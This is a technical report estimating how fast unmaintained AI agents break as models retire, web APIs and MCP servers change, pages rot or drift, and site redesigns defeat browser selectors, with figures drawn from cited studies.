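The list also goes out of date. One example in OpenRouter's documentation uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the fallback. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 in August 2026 and Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. An agent with that list would now work only if OpenRouter found another company that still offers one of the two models.

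### What the figures mean for an abandoned agent

Kim's recovery times don't apply to abandoned agents. The finding that 55% of late migrations came within three months covers only projects that eventually migrated, and abandoned agents, by definition, never do. If its provider returns an error and it has no working fallback, an abandoned agent will stay broken unless it can repair itself. Kim's data don't show how many projects were abandoned. Fewer than 1% of those in the sample were marked as archived, but owners often abandon a project without marking it.

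Research papers give a rough idea of how fast references to models go out of date when nobody updates them. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing published since 2018. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% had used at least one that was deprecated by June 2026, and 34.3% at least one that had shut down. In 1,348 papers, none of the closed models used were still available. The shares are probably higher now, since OpenAI shut down GPT-4, the model these papers used most, in October. These are not failure rates for agents, because a paper isn't a running program. Unlike Kim's data, though, the count also includes work that nobody returns to.

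An application can be broken without being abandoned. In Kim's figures, nearly half of the late migrations came more than three months after the shutdown, so an agent that has been requesting a retired model since September may still have an owner.

### The first day after retirement

Suppose the hourly news agent described earlier used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic retired on November 30, 2026. At ten o'clock on December 1, cron starts the script as usual. The libraries load and Anthropic accepts the key, but the script's request for the model to choose which pages to read returns a 404 error. If the script has no code to handle the error, it writes the error to its log and exits without downloading any pages or posting a summary. By the next morning the log contains 24 copies of the same error, and people who read the chat channel may have noticed that the summaries have stopped.

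One such error would not prove that the model had gone for good. In July 2026, developers on Google's forum reported 404 errors from Gemini 2.5 models months before the published shutdown date. *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* quotes an error message describing the model as "no longer available". In another thread, *Gemini 2.5 flash suddenly return 404*, Google staff blamed a configuration mistake and said that the correction took about 45 minutes to reach all regions. An hourly script might have missed a run or two and then resumed by itself. Anthropic's page lists Sonnet 4.5 as retired, so there is no reason to expect that model to return.

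In the silent version, the programmer added a few lines that catch any error from the model and substitute the sentence "No major news this hour". The script posts this at ten o'clock, and 23 more times by the next morning. The scheduler, the connection to Anthropic and the chat channel all seem to be working, and readers may assume that it is a quiet day. The agent's network traffic would reveal the failure, because the script no longer downloads any news pages between calling the model and posting. The operator's Anthropic account would also reveal it, because usage of Sonnet 4.5 should end on November 30.

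## How fast an agent's tools and web APIs change

Even with a working model, most agents can do little without the outside services they call. The hourly news agent posts through a chat service's API, and other agents search the web, look up flights or update a company's records. Good figures for how long these APIs last are hard to find, so any estimate has to rely on individual closures, two older studies and several recent surveys of MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

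### How a call works and how it can end

The agent's program gives the model each tool's name, purpose and parameters (the named settings it accepts). To use a tool, the model writes out values for these parameters, and the program turns them into a request to the service's address, or endpoint. In simpler agents, a programmer has written the request into the script. The reply starts with a status code. Codes in the 200s mean the service accepted the request, and codes in the 400s mean it refused. The data usually follow as labelled fields. The program either picks out the fields it needs or passes the whole reply to the model.

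Suppose an agent asks an imaginary weather service for tomorrow's temperature in Oslo. The request and the normal reply look like this:

```
GET /v1/forecast?city=Oslo&day=tomorrow

200 OK   {"temp": 4}
```

If nobody maintains the agent, it will send the same request in five years' time. The table shows what it might get back.

| What the provider did | Reply to the same request | Effect |
|---|---|---|
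| Closed the service | `410 Gone`, or no reply | The call fails |
| Switched off version 1 | `404 Not Found` | The call fails, although version 2 works |
| Renamed a field | `200 OK {"temperature": 4}` | A script that looks for `temp` finds nothing, but a model reading the whole reply would probably cope |
| Restricted access to paying customers | `403 Forbidden` | The call fails, although the key is genuine |
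| Switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit | `200 OK {"temp": 39}` | The agent forecasts a heatwave |

Real status codes can be misleading. After Spotify removed an endpoint for following artists, a music-discovery tool that used it got 403 errors. The developer dbesoain wrote on Spotify's community forum about mistaking these for a ban. The tool worked again once it used the new endpoint. In *Custom Search JSON API returns 403 PERMISSION_DENIED on new org*, another developer, spine, reported getting the same code from Google with three different keys, apparently because Google had closed the service to new customers. An investigator who finds 403 errors in an agent's log should therefore check the provider's change notices before concluding that a key has expired or that somebody has blocked the agent.

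### Recent closures and restrictions

Microsoft closed every price tier of its Bing Search APIs on August 11, 2025. It had announced the closure three months earlier, on May 12, according to PPC Land (2025). Microsoft recommended a search feature in its own agent platform, but that is a different product, and an old script can't switch to it without a programmer.

The travel technology company Amadeus gave users of its self-service APIs about five months' notice. In a letter reported by PhocusWire, the company told them it would disable their keys on July 17, 2026. In a statement, Amadeus (2026) dated press coverage of the plan to February 9. Enterprise customers kept their access. On the closing day, Amadeus also archived the code libraries that many programs used to call the service.

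Google has given the longest notice of the three. Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* tells users of the Custom Search JSON API, which returns web search results to programs, to move elsewhere by January 1, 2027, and its *Custom Search JSON API* confirms that the service will end that day. Google announced the change in January 2026, according to *Alternatives to the Google Search API* (2026), a page by Google's competitor Brave. Google offers replacements, but an agent that relies on the API will lose this search tool unless somebody applies for a replacement or rewrites the code.

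Providers can restrict access much faster than they close a service. Spotify's *Introducing some changes to our Web API* (2024) announced that apps in "development mode", Spotify's tier for tests and hobby projects, would lose song recommendations, audio analysis and several other functions that same day. On February 6, in *Update on Developer Access and Platform Security* (2026), Spotify gave existing apps in that mode 31 days before they would need a paid Premium account and lose some endpoints. Spotify's *February 2026 Web API Dev Mode Changes* (2026) lists dozens of breaking changes. For example, the `tracks` field of a playlist became `items`, and the maximum number of results per search fell from 50 to 10.

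On March 9, the day the new rules were due to start, Spotify postponed the endpoint changes for existing apps without giving a new date, but it kept the Premium requirement. An abandoned agent whose owner had a free account would therefore have lost access even though its requests were still valid. The assumption that the bills are still paid doesn't cover this case, because Premium would have been a new bill that the owner had never agreed to pay.

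In July, Spotify also began counting usage limits per developer account instead of per app, according to its *Web API Changelog* (2026). An agent can therefore run out of quota because its owner's other programs are using it up. This failure is easy to diagnose because the API returns code 429 with the reason `QUOTA_EXCEEDED`.

Amadeus and Spotify both exempted their larger customers from the changes. How long an agent's access will last therefore depends on its account tier as well as the provider.

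### What older studies found

Changes to web APIs were breaking programs long before language models used them. In *Web API Fragility*, Espinha, Zaidman and Gross (2014) intercepted and altered the replies that 48 popular Android apps received from their services. Removing fields crashed 10 of the apps, and changing a field's data type crashed three. Adding fields or changing the layout of the data caused no problems. So a provider can keep adding to a service for years without harming old programs, but renaming a field can break them because the field they use is gone. The same team had earlier found that some providers forced users to move to a new version within four months.

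*A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (Yasmin, Tian and Yang, 2020) compared successive versions of services in a public directory. It found 251 versions that introduced breaking changes, and for 87.3% of them the previous version's specification had not marked anything as deprecated. Of 219 services that marked something as deprecated, 214 never gave a removal time, and only three warned the calling program itself.

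These figures are not failure rates, because a provider can keep an old version running after releasing a new one. They also reflect one company more than the web as a whole, since 102 of the 133 services behind the 87.3% belonged to Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. But they show why an analyst shouldn't take the lack of a published end date as evidence that a service is safe to rely on.

### How agents find tools through MCP

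The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard that agents use to find and call outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, often by passing requests to an ordinary web API. Usually, the agent's software connects to the server and asks for a list of its tools, the model chooses one, and the software sends the call (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*).

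This arrangement can help an agent keep working when its tools change. If a provider renames a parameter, the agent gets the new name the next time it fetches the list, and the model can use it unless it repeats an outdated form of the call learned in training. An agent with a fixed description on its own disk would keep using the old name.

But MCP adds another program that somebody has to maintain. If the API behind a server changes and the server's author has lost interest, the tool breaks, even though the agent and the server can still communicate. Guo and colleagues found that 40.9% of 8,060 servers had been updated in the previous 90 days, and that 21.9% had not been updated for over a year. The second figure is odd, because MCP was less than a year old at the time. Some of those projects were probably not originally written for MCP.

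### How often MCP servers change

The official MCP registry is a public list in which anyone can publish a server. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) took a full copy of the registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers, and compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or web address.

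Kraishan classes 40.6% of the multi-version servers as having changed silently, because the names stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. Most of these servers had reworded their description (36.4% of the multi-version servers), which often makes no difference to how a tool works. More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host under the same name. Also, 15.7% withdrew a package or an address, which would break an agent that depended on it.

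These percentages leave out the 12,743 servers with only one version. Across the whole registry, about 21% of servers changed and 1.7% moved host. But the registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the census can't detect a tool that kept its name but began to do something else.

When a server moves to a new host, an abandoned agent that looks it up by name each time will send its data to the new host, whoever runs it. An agent that has saved the old address will work only as long as the old host responds.

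A minority of servers account for most changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the registry for 89 days up to July 28, 2026. Among servers with enough observations, three-quarters never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. Kraishan found that when servers did change, the first change often came on the day they were published. An agent that relies on a server that has gone unchanged for a long time is therefore less exposed to change than the registry's averages suggest.

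### The July 2026 revision and why old agents survived it

Before the revision of July 28, 2026, every MCP connection began with a handshake. The agent's software sent an `initialize` request with a protocol version, the server replied with the version it would use, and only then could the agent call a tool. The revision removed this step. Each request now carries its own version information, and software can send a separate `server/discover` request to find out what a server supports. An old agent still opens with the handshake, so it can't use a server that supports only the new protocol.

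Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, measured how many servers had made the change. They drew a random sample of 1,000 remote endpoints from the registry and sent each one an old-style and a new-style opening request on October 24 and again on November 24. They did not log in or call any tools.

| Result | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old protocol only | 499 | 400 |
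| Both protocols | 98 | 123 |
| New protocol only | 29 | 26 |
| Login required | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Other | 42 | 57 |

Of the endpoints that revealed which protocol they used, 80% supported only the old one in October and 73% in November. In November, four months after the revision, an abandoned agent that predated it could still have connected to 523 of the 549 endpoints. Software that supported only the new protocol could have connected to 149.

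The reason is backward compatibility, which means that servers keep accepting old requests after they start accepting new ones. Between October and November, 27 endpoints that had accepted only the old protocol began to accept both, although 16 of these were under one domain and may reflect a single operator's decision. None of the 513 endpoints that accepted the old protocol in October, and whose protocol could be identified in both months, had dropped it by November. If the endpoints were independent, a withdrawal rate above about 0.6% a month, or 7% a year, would be unlikely, but some share an operator, which makes this limit less firm.

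A server's owner has little reason to reject old requests while many customers still send them. One app developer told Espinha and colleagues that 5% of users were still running the app's first version. The MCP specification sets no date for retiring old versions, and 17 endpoints in the November sample still answered with the original 2024 version. Backward compatibility only postpones the break, however, and four months is too short to show how long owners will keep supporting the old protocol.

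### How to read the rise in unreachable endpoints

The number of unreachable endpoints rose from 40 to 119 in a month, but a single host accounted for 47 of the November failures, all of them in setting up an encrypted connection. Without that host, the count rose from 40 to 72, so the full increase isn't good evidence that about 8% of MCP servers disappear every month.

Such clusters are likely because many servers share infrastructure. Wang and colleagues found that the 1,000 endpoints belong to only 685 domains, and 110 of them use one hosting platform, so one faulty host can look like dozens of separate failures. Some failures are temporary. Six of the 40 endpoints that were unreachable in October responded in November.

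The number of usable endpoints that became unusable is a better guide to an agent's prospects. Excluding the faulty host, 580 endpoints revealed their protocol without a login in October, and 40 of them (6.9%) no longer did so in November. Of these 40, 22 were unreachable, eight had begun to require a login, and ten gave some other unusable reply. According to the registry, three of the eight had moved to a new address. They now required a login at the old one, so an agent that had saved the old address would have stopped working.

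If 6.9% failed every month, 58% would fail within a year. Counting only the unreachable ones gives 3.8% a month, or 37% a year. Both figures are probably too high for an established server, because more than half of the sample's entries were less than two months old in October, and short-lived projects tend to disappear early. Two snapshots also can't distinguish a temporary outage from a permanent closure.

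Extrapolating from short-term rates in this registry can be misleading. In Bharti's study, the daily rate of changes implied that 35.8% of servers would change within 30 days, but only 11.9% did, because the same servers kept changing. The error should be smaller for closures, since a server can close for good only once, but temporary outages can recur on the same server.

### Why silent changes are worse than errors

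A silent change is worse than an error because nothing in the log reveals the failure. The weather agent would report 39 degrees in Oslo until somebody complained, and an agent that orders stock or deletes records could do more harm the longer it ran.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how live commercial services respond to faulty requests. In one test, the researchers sent five endpoints a parameter that wasn't in the service's published description. One endpoint rejected the request, and the other four ignored the parameter and returned normal results. An old agent sends the same kind of request after a provider renames a parameter, because it still uses the old name. If the parameter was a filter, the service may now return unfiltered results without any error. Five endpoints are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that an agent can't count on getting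 an error.

The main experiment used 219 altered requests to services from 27 companies. When the description listed the permitted values in a form that software could check, all 111 invalid requests produced an error. When it explained them only in a sentence for human readers, 44 of 61 failed silently. A search for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees gave 28,417 results when the size range was written as "51,200", but 160,884 when it was written as "51-200", the same number as with no size range. If a provider switched from one format to the other, an old agent could get nearly six times as many names and treat them all as matches.

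Language models rarely caught such failures. The model tried a different value in only 11 of the 94 test runs that ended with an empty result, and it never found one that worked. In 41% of the runs, it told the user that no matching records existed.

The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company whose gateway they used to reach the services. That gateway produced 110 of the 111 errors before the requests reached the services, so an agent that calls the same services directly may see fewer errors and more silent failures. Silent failures also occur in MCP servers. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) analyses 833 fault reports from 473 actively maintained projects and describes faults such as settings that a server accepts but doesn't apply.

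### A yearly failure rate for a tool

If a tool's provider has announced an end date that applies to the agent's account, that date should replace any failure rate. For a tool with no announced end date, the table gives a starting estimate of the chance that it will stop working for an unchanged agent within a year.

| Tool | Starting estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Paid or enterprise API from a large company | 5% | 2–15% |
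| Free, trial or hobby tier of a commercial API | 15% | 5–40% |
| Remote MCP server run by an individual or small project | 35% | 15–60% |

Only the last row is based on measurements. Its starting estimate is close to the 37% that follows from Wang and colleagues' count of unreachable endpoints, and the top of its range is close to the 58% for all endpoints that became unusable. The bottom is close to 15.7%, the share of multi-version servers that withdrew a package or address in Kraishan's census of the registry's first eleven months. The other two rows are judgements based on a handful of cases. The Bing closure shows that paying customers can lose a service too, and the Amadeus and Spotify cases are why small accounts have a higher rate.

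A tool that has worked unchanged for a year belongs in the lower half of its range of failure rates, because the most fragile tools tend to fail early. If an agent uses several tools on one host, the risk of that host failing should be counted only once. A yearly failure rate of 35% corresponds to about 3.5% a month and a half-life of 19 months, but if the rate could be anywhere from 15% to 60%, the half-life could be anywhere from nine months to more than four years.

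The table covers only failures that stop the tool from working. No comparable measurement exists of how often a service changes the meaning of a request it still accepts, so the true rate of failure is higher by an unknown amount. In one common case, the service ignores a filter in the request. An investigator with access to the tool can check for this by sending the agent's usual request with and without the filter. If a large search returns the same number of results both times, the service is probably ignoring the filter.

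## How fast web pages disappear or change

Many agents also read ordinary web pages, whose owners rarely give notice before deleting or rewriting them. An agent can lose a page through link rot, when the address no longer leads to any page, or through content drift, when the address still works but the page has changed. Recent studies of link rot imply half-lives from about two years to more than fourteen, so the choice of figure for a given page matters.

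### Four measurements of link rot

The best-known figures come from the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. Its study *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024) took about 91,000 pages from each year between 2013 and 2023 from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies part of the web. The researchers tried to open the pages in October 2023. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) checked 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages. *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks* (Bowers, Stanton and Zittrain, 2021) followed about 1.6 million links from New York Times articles to specific pages on other sites.

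In *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) compared 15 crawls (automated collections of pages) of German university websites from 2013 to 2021. They used the overlap between crawls, rather than tests of individual addresses, to estimate how fast addresses drop out.

| Sample | What counts as lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl pages, 2013–2023 | A missing domain or one of nine error codes | 25% overall; 38% from 2013, 8% from 2023 |
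| Wayback Machine addresses, first saved 1996–2021 | Anything that doesn't end in a success code | 65% overall; about 60% from 2012–2021 |
| New York Times links, 1996–2019 | A removed or unreachable page | 25% overall; 6% from 2018, 43% from 2008, 72% from 1998 |
| German university addresses, 2013–2021 | An address that leaves the set the crawler could reach | 27% a year |

### Why the figures differ

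Part of the difference is due to the pages' ages. Pew collected its newest pages in March and April 2023, and 8% of them had disappeared within about half a year, while some of the Wayback Machine addresses were more than 25 years old.

The figures also depend on how each study defines a dead page. If a site refuses automated visitors with a 403 error, or exists but takes too long to answer, the page counts as alive in Pew's study and as dead in that of Garg and colleagues. Pew chose its nine codes to make its estimate as conservative as possible. The broader definition is more useful for an agent, which can't use a page it can't open. But Garg and colleagues ran their checks from the Internet Archive, which some sites specifically block, so their figure may be too high for an agent on an ordinary server.

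The samples also contain different kinds of pages. For *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine*, Garg, Alam and colleagues (2025) deliberately reduced the share of popular domains, which gave small sites more weight. About a third of the domains in their sample no longer existed in 2023. Journalists at the Times presumably linked to better-maintained sites.

The German figure of 27% probably overstates how many pages disappear, because a page that is still online would drop out of the crawls if no other page linked to it.

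### Half-lives, and why one rate doesn't fit

If pages disappear at a constant 27% a year, 73% are left after one year, 53% after two and 39% after three. The half-life is ln 0.5 / ln 0.73, or about 2.2 years. In Pew's data, 62% of the pages from 2013 were left after ten years. If they disappeared at a constant rate, 4.7% were lost each year and the half-life is 10 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.62, or about 14.5 years. The same calculation for the Wayback Machine addresses first saved between 2012 and 2021 gives a half-life of roughly four and a half years.

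Garg and colleagues give much shorter half-lives: two years overall, nine for home pages and one for pages deeper in a site. They calculated these only from dead addresses, leaving out those that still worked. Their poster, also called *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, gives 15 to 20 years for addresses from the 1990s and six months to three years for those from 2003 to 2021. An address first saved in 2020 and dead by 2023 can't have lasted much longer than three years, so these figures don't show that newer pages are more fragile. It is also doubtful that home pages last longer, since about 40% of both home pages and deeper pages first saved since 2012 were still working.

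A constant rate is a poor description anyway, because many pages die young and the survivors tend to last. This can be seen by comparing Pew's pages from 2023, 2021 and 2013:

| Time since Pew's source copied the page | Share left at the end | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 92% | 15% |
| Half a year to 2.5 years | 80% | 7% |
| 2.5 to 10 years | 62% | 3% |

The first row may be too high, since some of Pew's nine codes, such as 503 ("service unavailable"), can be temporary. But older studies found the same pattern. *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* describes a study in which 23% of the links in computer science papers failed at first, and about 5% a year after that. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009) describes another early study, in which about 67% of a random set of pages disappeared in four years, after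 which the set became stable.

The German data now support the same conclusion. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) found that a single rate didn't fit them. A model with a lasting core of about 6% of the addresses fit better, with the rest turning over faster than 27% a year. In Common Crawl, where the paper counted whole domains instead of single addresses, the core was about 40%. As in the mixed groups of agents described earlier, the fragile members drop out first.

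The Times links are an exception. The surviving share falls from 94% for links from 2018 to 57% for those from 2008, or about 5% a year. It then falls to 28% for links from 1998, or about 7% a year, so the older links seem to have failed slightly faster. Pages from the 1990s may have been more fragile, though. The comparison can't separate the effect of a page's age from that of the year it was made. Pew's figures have the same weakness.

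An investigator can estimate a page's age from its first copy in the Wayback Machine, as Garg and colleagues did. The investigator can then reasonably assume a loss of 3% to 7% a year for pages that have been up for several years. For a page that appeared last month, 15% is a better guess, and the true figure could be much higher.

### Pages that stay but change

*Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) measured how often web pages changed after scientific articles cited them between 1997 and 2012. For 241,091 references, an archive held a reliable copy of the page from around the time of publication. The text of the live page in August 2015 differed from that copy in 76% of cases.

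Even a trivial edit could count as a change in this test. When Jones and colleagues also accepted pages that were very similar to the originals, about 60% to 70% of those cited in 2012 had survived. Pages changed at very different rates. The home page of a neutrino observatory changed completely in about three months, while an astronomy table at the University of Hawaii was identical after 19 years.

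Bowers and colleagues instead had human reviewers check whether 4,500 Times links that still worked led to pages that still had the information the article had referred to. In 13% of cases, they didn't. The share was 4% for links from 2019 and 25% for links from 2009, which suggests that roughly another 2% of working links drift each year. For example, a 2008 link to the page of a New York City Council member now led to the page of whoever held the seat.

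Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, reports a more recent and still lower figure. In October 2026, Zhang fetched 4,795 web addresses cited in a 2023 collection of expert-checked answers. At first, 21.9% of the sources seemed to have drifted. The figure fell to 5.8% once Zhang removed responses that reported success but didn't contain the page, such as bot checks and empty page frames. Earlier drift figures that relied on automatic comparison may contain some of the same error.

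As with link rot, the risk of change seems to fall with age. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) tracked changes to several kinds of Wikipedia text. In every group with enough changes to analyse, text became less likely to change the longer it had gone unchanged.

Redirects can have the same effect as drift by sending an agent to a working page with the wrong content. Of the 9.5 million redirecting addresses that Garg and colleagues classified, 6 million led only to another form of the same address, such as the encrypted version. The other 3.5 million led elsewhere, and requests for deleted pages often ended at the site's home page.

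How much these changes matter depends on the agent's job. A model that reads the whole page can cope with new wording, so the human-judged figures fit it better than the 76%. An agent that watches a news site's front page needs the page to change. An agent that uses the council page to find out who represents a district would also benefit from the new version, but one that uses it for facts about the former member would now describe the wrong person.

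### A fixed list of pages or a fresh search

Suppose an agent needs all 20 of the web addresses in its script. The Times links lost about 5% a year to link rot and 2% to drift, so 8% a year is a plausible loss for an ordinary page. At that rate, the chance that all 20 pages are still usable after a year is 0.92^20, or about 19%. Half of such agents would lose their first page within five months.

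| Yearly loss per page | Chance of keeping 1 page | All of 5 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 86% | 54% |
| 8% | 92% | 66% | 19% |
| 15% | 85% | 44% | 4% |
| 27% | 73% | 21% | 0.2% |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent needs all 20 pages. At 8% a year it loses only 1.6 pages on average, and if it could manage with any 15 of the 20, its chance of getting through the year would be above 99%. So the first thing to check is what the script does when a page is missing. If it skips the page and carries on, link rot will reduce the agent's output for years before stopping it.

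The calculation also assumes that each page disappears independently of the others, which isn't true of pages on the same site. More than a third of the pages that Pew found missing were on domains that had disappeared entirely. If all 20 pages are on one site, the agent has a better than 19% chance of keeping every page, but it is also more likely to lose them all at once.

Some agents read a site's machine interface, or API, instead of its ordinary pages, and the interface can be less durable than the site itself. Macgregor and Davidson (2025), in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, found that over 20% of Europe's online research repositories and over 40% of their machine interfaces were dead. Some of the dead repositories had moved to a new address without redirecting visitors from the old one, so a script with the old address could not find them, though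 a person could by searching.

Link rot barely affects an agent that runs a new search each time, because search results consist mostly of pages that are online now. Such an agent depends on its search tool, which may close, as Bing's did. The hourly news agent falls in between if it finds its stories through the front pages of a few news sites, because it needs those front pages but loses little when any one article disappears.

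### Web archives as a fallback

An archive may still have a copy of a page that has disappeared. In the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten*, Sawood Alam looked up the 5.4 million addresses in Pew's full dataset, which also includes links from news sites, government sites and Wikipedia. About a quarter were dead. The Wayback Machine had copies of more than half of these, so about one address in ten had neither a live page nor a Wayback Machine copy.

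The Wayback Machine's coverage was worse for older pages. It had only about 38% of the dead general web pages from 2013. It had nearly all the dead pages from the last three years of the sample, but only because the Internet Archive had imported recent data from Common Crawl, where Pew got its pages. For dead links from 2013 Times articles, it had copies of about 96%, but Alam took those links from articles that were themselves in the archive, which made copies of the linked pages more likely.

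An archived copy may also date from the wrong time. Jones and colleagues could confirm that an archive held the version an author had cited for only about 30% of more than a million references. Archived copies also do not change, which suits an agent that needs a table of physical constants and may even protect it from content drift, but makes them useless to an agent that tracks prices or news.

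The agent also has to look in the archive. A script that requests a fixed address and gets a 404 error won't try the Wayback Machine unless its programmer included that step. An agent whose model chooses which addresses to open might try it without being instructed to, and this is one of the few repairs that need no change to the agent's code.

An abandoned agent that falls back on the Internet Archive for news will probably find fewer recent articles there each year. The archive already has trouble saving pages that require a login or payment, block bots or depend heavily on JavaScript, the code that runs in a visitor's browser. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) describes how publishers, including The New York Times and The Guardian, began blocking the archive because they feared AI companies would take their articles from its collection.

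## How long browser automation survives redesigns and bot defenses

Some agents control a browser to log in, fill in forms and press buttons. They can fail when a site's owner rearranges the page or blocks automated visitors, even if the address still works and the site offers everything it used to.

### Two ways to find a button

The older method of browser automation uses selectors, which are short expressions that each point to one element in a page's code, for example by its ID or position. A programmer writes each selector once, and the script uses it on every visit. In the newer method, a language model reads the page's text or a screenshot on each visit and decides where to click.

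Suppose an agent has to log in to a site whose page begins like this:

```
<header>
  <button id="signup">Sign up</button>
  <button id="login">Log in</button>
</header>
```

The owner then redesigns the site, renames the login button and moves it to the foot of the page:

```
<header>
  <button id="demo">Book a demo</button>
  <button id="sales">Contact sales</button>
</header>
...
<footer>
  <a href="/account">Sign in</a>
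</footer>
```

The result depends on which selector the programmer chose.

| Selector | What it looks for | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| `#login` | The element with the ID "login" | Finds nothing, and the script stops with an error |
| `//button[text()="Log in"]` | A button labelled "Log in" | Finds nothing, and the script stops with an error |
| `/html/body/header/button[2]` | The second button in the header | Clicks "Contact sales" |

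The last selector is an absolute XPath, which gives the full route through the page's code to the element. It is the most fragile kind because a small change in the element's position is enough to break it. *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation* (2022) gives the example of YouTube's History link, which moved from third to fifth place in a menu. The paper adds that selectors based on IDs are sturdier but fail when a developer changes the IDs.

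A wrong click can be worse than an error because the script carries on. *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* (Kluge and Stocco, 2025) describes a selector on Zoom's home page that pointed to the company's phone number in September 2022 but to the "Support" button four months later.

A model that reads the new page would probably find the link, since "Sign in" means the same as "Log in" and the link's position hardly matters. It could fail if the owner had replaced the words with an unlabelled icon or if a pop-up covered the link. Many agents combine the two methods, for example by having a model decide what to do and a tool with fixed selectors do the clicking. An investigator should therefore look for selectors in the code even if the agent uses a recent model.

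### How often selectors break

The best figures come from research on automated website tests, which use selectors the same way. Kluge and Stocco followed 933 elements on the home pages of 30 popular sites through archived versions four months apart, from 2018 to 2023. Between one version and the next, 26% of XPaths broke. In 19% of the 10,376 comparisons, neither the XPath nor the ID still worked.

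If 19% of selectors failed every four months, about 48% would fail within a year, and the half-life would be about 13 months. For XPaths alone, the half-life would be about nine months. These half-lives may be too short, because some elements probably change repeatedly while others stay the same for years. Kluge and Stocco also used an older set of 809 comparisons between versions one to five years apart, in which 63% of the elements had broken selectors. That fits a half-life of eight months to three and a half years, depending on how the gaps between versions were distributed.

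Home pages may also change more often than the account pages and forms that an agent typically uses. But the comparisons include only elements that still existed in the later version, so they exclude failures caused by the owner removing a button.

Most scripts need several selectors. If a script needs five, and each independently has a 19% chance of failing within four months, the script has about a 34% chance of lasting that long. The chance is higher if selectors tend to break together, as they do in a full redesign.

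Data-extraction scripts, or wrappers, have the same weakness. *Wrapper Maintenance* (2011) describes 27 wrappers that researchers monitored from May 1999 to March 2000. About 30 site changes affected the wrappers' output, or roughly one per wrapper every nine months. The web has changed too much since then for this rate to apply today, but few other studies have tracked working scripts over time.

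Developers often change selectors, usually because the old ones no longer work, and an abandoned script gets none of these corrections. Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBreak*, found 9,572 selector changes in 211 open-source projects. In four of the projects, they put the old selector back into the updated test 580 times, and the test failed in 449 cases (77%). They also cite an earlier analysis of 1,065 broken website tests in which fragile selectors caused 73.6% of the failures.

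### Web agents on changed interfaces

Browser automation that uses a language model can keep working after very large design changes. *Social-Annotate* (2026) describes a browser extension that collects social media posts, using a language model to find the parts of each page afresh. It worked on saved copies of Twitter, now X, from 2010, 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2026, though it could not read the posts' dates in the 2010 copy. A script with fixed selectors would probably not last 16 years. But the researchers could not test clicks on saved pages, and LinkedIn's page was too long for the model to process.

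Agents that save notes about how they did a task can lose some of this flexibility. In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) tested this with 180 tasks on GitLab, a site where programmers manage code. Agents built up notes on version 15, then attempted the same tasks on version 18 without being able to update the notes.

| System | Fresh start on version 18 | With notes from version 15 | Difference |
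|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 88 of 180 | 62 of 180 | −14.4 points |
| ReasoningBank | 90 of 180 | 70 of 180 | −11.1 points |
| SKILL.nb | 110 of 180 | 111 of 180 | +0.6 points |

The old notes often contained details, such as element identifiers, that no longer matched the page. SKILL.nb stores a plain-language description of each step next to the code and uses that description when a check shows that the code no longer fits.

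All three systems did better on the new version than on version 15 when they started fresh, so the new version was not harder in itself. An abandoned agent would therefore lose less than 11 to 14 points compared with its own past performance. In the paper's main test, on the old version, the first two systems completed about 40% and 45% of the GitLab tasks. With old notes on the new version, they completed 34% and 39%, about six points less, whereas an agent without notes would have improved. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when tools changed.

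How well an agent copes with redesigns also depends on whether it reads a page's code or looks at screenshots. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs based on different periods of the web, and set the same tasks in every design. One small model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, completed 20% to 28% of tasks, depending on the design, when it read the page's code, and 3% to 21% when it worked from screenshots with numbered labels on the elements. People completed about 97%.

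Training on a single design made agents more fragile. A smaller Qwen model that Ishmam and Marino trained on the oldest design succeeded 23% of the time on that design but only 10% on one typical of today's web. These models are much weaker than those now available, so the size of the losses probably doesn't carry over to an agent on a current hosted model, though the advantage of text over screenshots might.

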